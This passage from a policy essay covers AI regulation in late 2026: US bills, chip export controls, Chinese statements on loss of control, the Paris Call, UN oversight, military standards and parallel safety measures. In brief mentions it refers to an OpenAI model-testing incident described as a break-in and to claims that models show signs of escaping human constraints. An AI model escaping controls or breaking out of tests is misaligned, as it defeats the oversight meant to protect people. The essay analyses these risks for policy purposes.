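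Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have applied to that break-in. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and systems that the company offers to others. The break-in began inside a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. This gap matters because developers use unreleased models to build their successors. The largest fine, $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, may also be too small. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a company close to winning a race could afford to pay the fine for a while.

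The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules for ordinary times, but its sponsors disagree about how far it should override state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws. Her version would also require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, hadn't agreed to the changes.

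Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote. Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Democrats will hold about 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, so they would need roughly 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

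### Export controls

Politicians who cite China as a reason not to slow AI development often accept costly measures aimed at China. Export controls, for example, stop companies such as Nvidia from selling their most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. The chipmakers lose sales, but the United States hopes to keep a longer lead.

The Trump administration hasn't applied the export controls consistently. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, it agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to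 China.

The department tightened the rules in November, amid a scandal over an Nvidia customer that officials suspected of smuggling. A new rule addressed a loophole through which Chinese developers had rented restricted chips in data centres abroad. Some members of Congress want to go further and permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them. Johnson, who opposed a moratorium on AI, and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Politicians can therefore use the threat from a rival to justify costly measures too, provided the measures hurt the rival more.

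Export controls may keep China behind in AI, but whether they also protect people from AI itself depends on how the US government uses its lead. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want to use some of that lead to make AI safer. A government that opposes any slowdown won't do that, so the controls may not make American models any less dangerous.

### China's warnings and refusals

Chinese leaders speak about loss of control more openly than Trump does. Xi warned of it in June, and in July he said countries must work together to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (Qiushi, 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion might threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies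 Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no stronger language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

China's Foreign Ministry nevertheless criticised Amodei's September essay, which said that democracies should keep their AI lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they had room to slow down. The ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. This is consistent with the statements by Xi and *Qiushi*, which were about a danger from AI, because the ministry was objecting to a description of China as the danger. Amodei's essay presented both dangers, and Chinese officials could accept the first while treating the second as proof of bad faith.

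Being behind also gives China a simpler reason to refuse a slowdown. Leia Wang, a Carnegie scholar, told CBS News that the Chinese government sees calls to slow down as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the country that is behind has more to gain from racing. The warning in *Qiushi* is good evidence that the party lets its theorists treat extinction as a serious subject, but publishing it didn't require China to give anything up.

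China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up work on AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). How much the standards constrain Chinese developers will depend on whether regulators can use them to hold back a model. Cruz's claim that Chinese developers have no safety limits looks too strong, since Wang says many Chinese companies agree that governments must regulate AI.

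Talks between the US and Chinese governments have produced little that binds either of them. After Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, China announced that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Trump acknowledged discussing "guardrails", but the White House didn't confirm a new dialogue. The two leaders later agreed that safety measures were necessary, iDNES.cz reports. Unlike the treaty Sanders wanted, this agreement lets each government choose its own measures and decide whether they are enough.

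### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Other governments have tried to write shared rules. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so a company could keep its promise while testing very little. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Trump's accord is also voluntary, but it includes Google and Meta and now has dates.

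Two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The request is not binding, though it could give governments a deadline to work towards. But Trump had told the UN in September that he would encourage the technology instead of restraining it (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026).

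The American government joins international agreements on AI when they help it compete in the AI race. On 15 November it signed a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains.

### Have the warnings lowered military standards?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, think claims about extinction and a race with China have together made AI less safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) starts from risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop such thresholds for nuclear power. He suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, experts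 should measure a risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept.

Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations now make any harm from unreliable AI look acceptable by comparing it with the much larger disaster of losing to China or losing control of superintelligence. These groups also use engineering terms such as "safety case" more loosely than engineers do. The armed forces then adopt AI that would fail their traditional standards and has faults adversaries can exploit. If this is right, the AI race weakens national security.

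Some evidence supports the part about China. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries can do. The Pentagon had asked to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Trump's accord also fits their complaint, since the companies will set their own minimum standards.

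But Michael had a reasonable case. One of his examples was an interceptor in space that would have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. A rule requiring a person to control every step might make such a weapon useless, and a missile that got through could kill many more people than an occasional malfunction. He was also answering questions from elected senators, which is part of the public scrutiny Khlaaf and West want. Updating a policy doesn't necessarily weaken it, although all his examples were autonomous systems the Pentagon wants to use.

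The evidence about extinction warnings is weaker. Michael cited the adversary, the war in Iran and new technology, and he could have cited all three if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Many people who warn of extinction want stricter testing, although part of the criticism fairly applies to Amodei, who supports arming democracies with most kinds of AI. Khlaaf and West also overrate the nuclear era's safety record. The Air Force's slowness to replace its older weapons shows that fear of a rival was enough to weaken safety then, and it may be enough now.

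### Joint restraint or safety in parallel

Sanders wants the two countries to restrain themselves together. Sheehan instead suggests what he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country keeps advancing the technology but also reduces the risks because it thinks its own security requires this. Neither has to trust the other or wait for a treaty. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, also doubts that a coordinated slowdown is the right way to approach the Chinese government. She would start with smaller joint projects, such as sharing cybersecurity practices and keeping AI away from terrorists.

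Suppose two countries' AI programmes each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, making the total risk 19%. If one country halves its own risk without slowing down, the total falls to 14.5% even if the other changes nothing. If both do so, it falls to just under 10%. Each country benefits from its own effort, much as the United States would have benefited from cutting CFCs alone. Better containment, protection against theft and a working shutdown mechanism could all reduce risk without slowing development, and both governments have begun to ask for such measures.

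Safety in parallel works less well for measures that take time. If halving the risk means falling six months behind, a government that fears its rival will refuse unless the rival accepts a similar delay, so the two countries again need an agreement. It also leaves both programmes running at full speed. If the speed of recursive self-improvement is the main danger, as Amodei believes, better safeguards on each side may not be enough. Parallel measures could still make a later agreement easier, because two governments that already inspect their own developers would have something to show each other.
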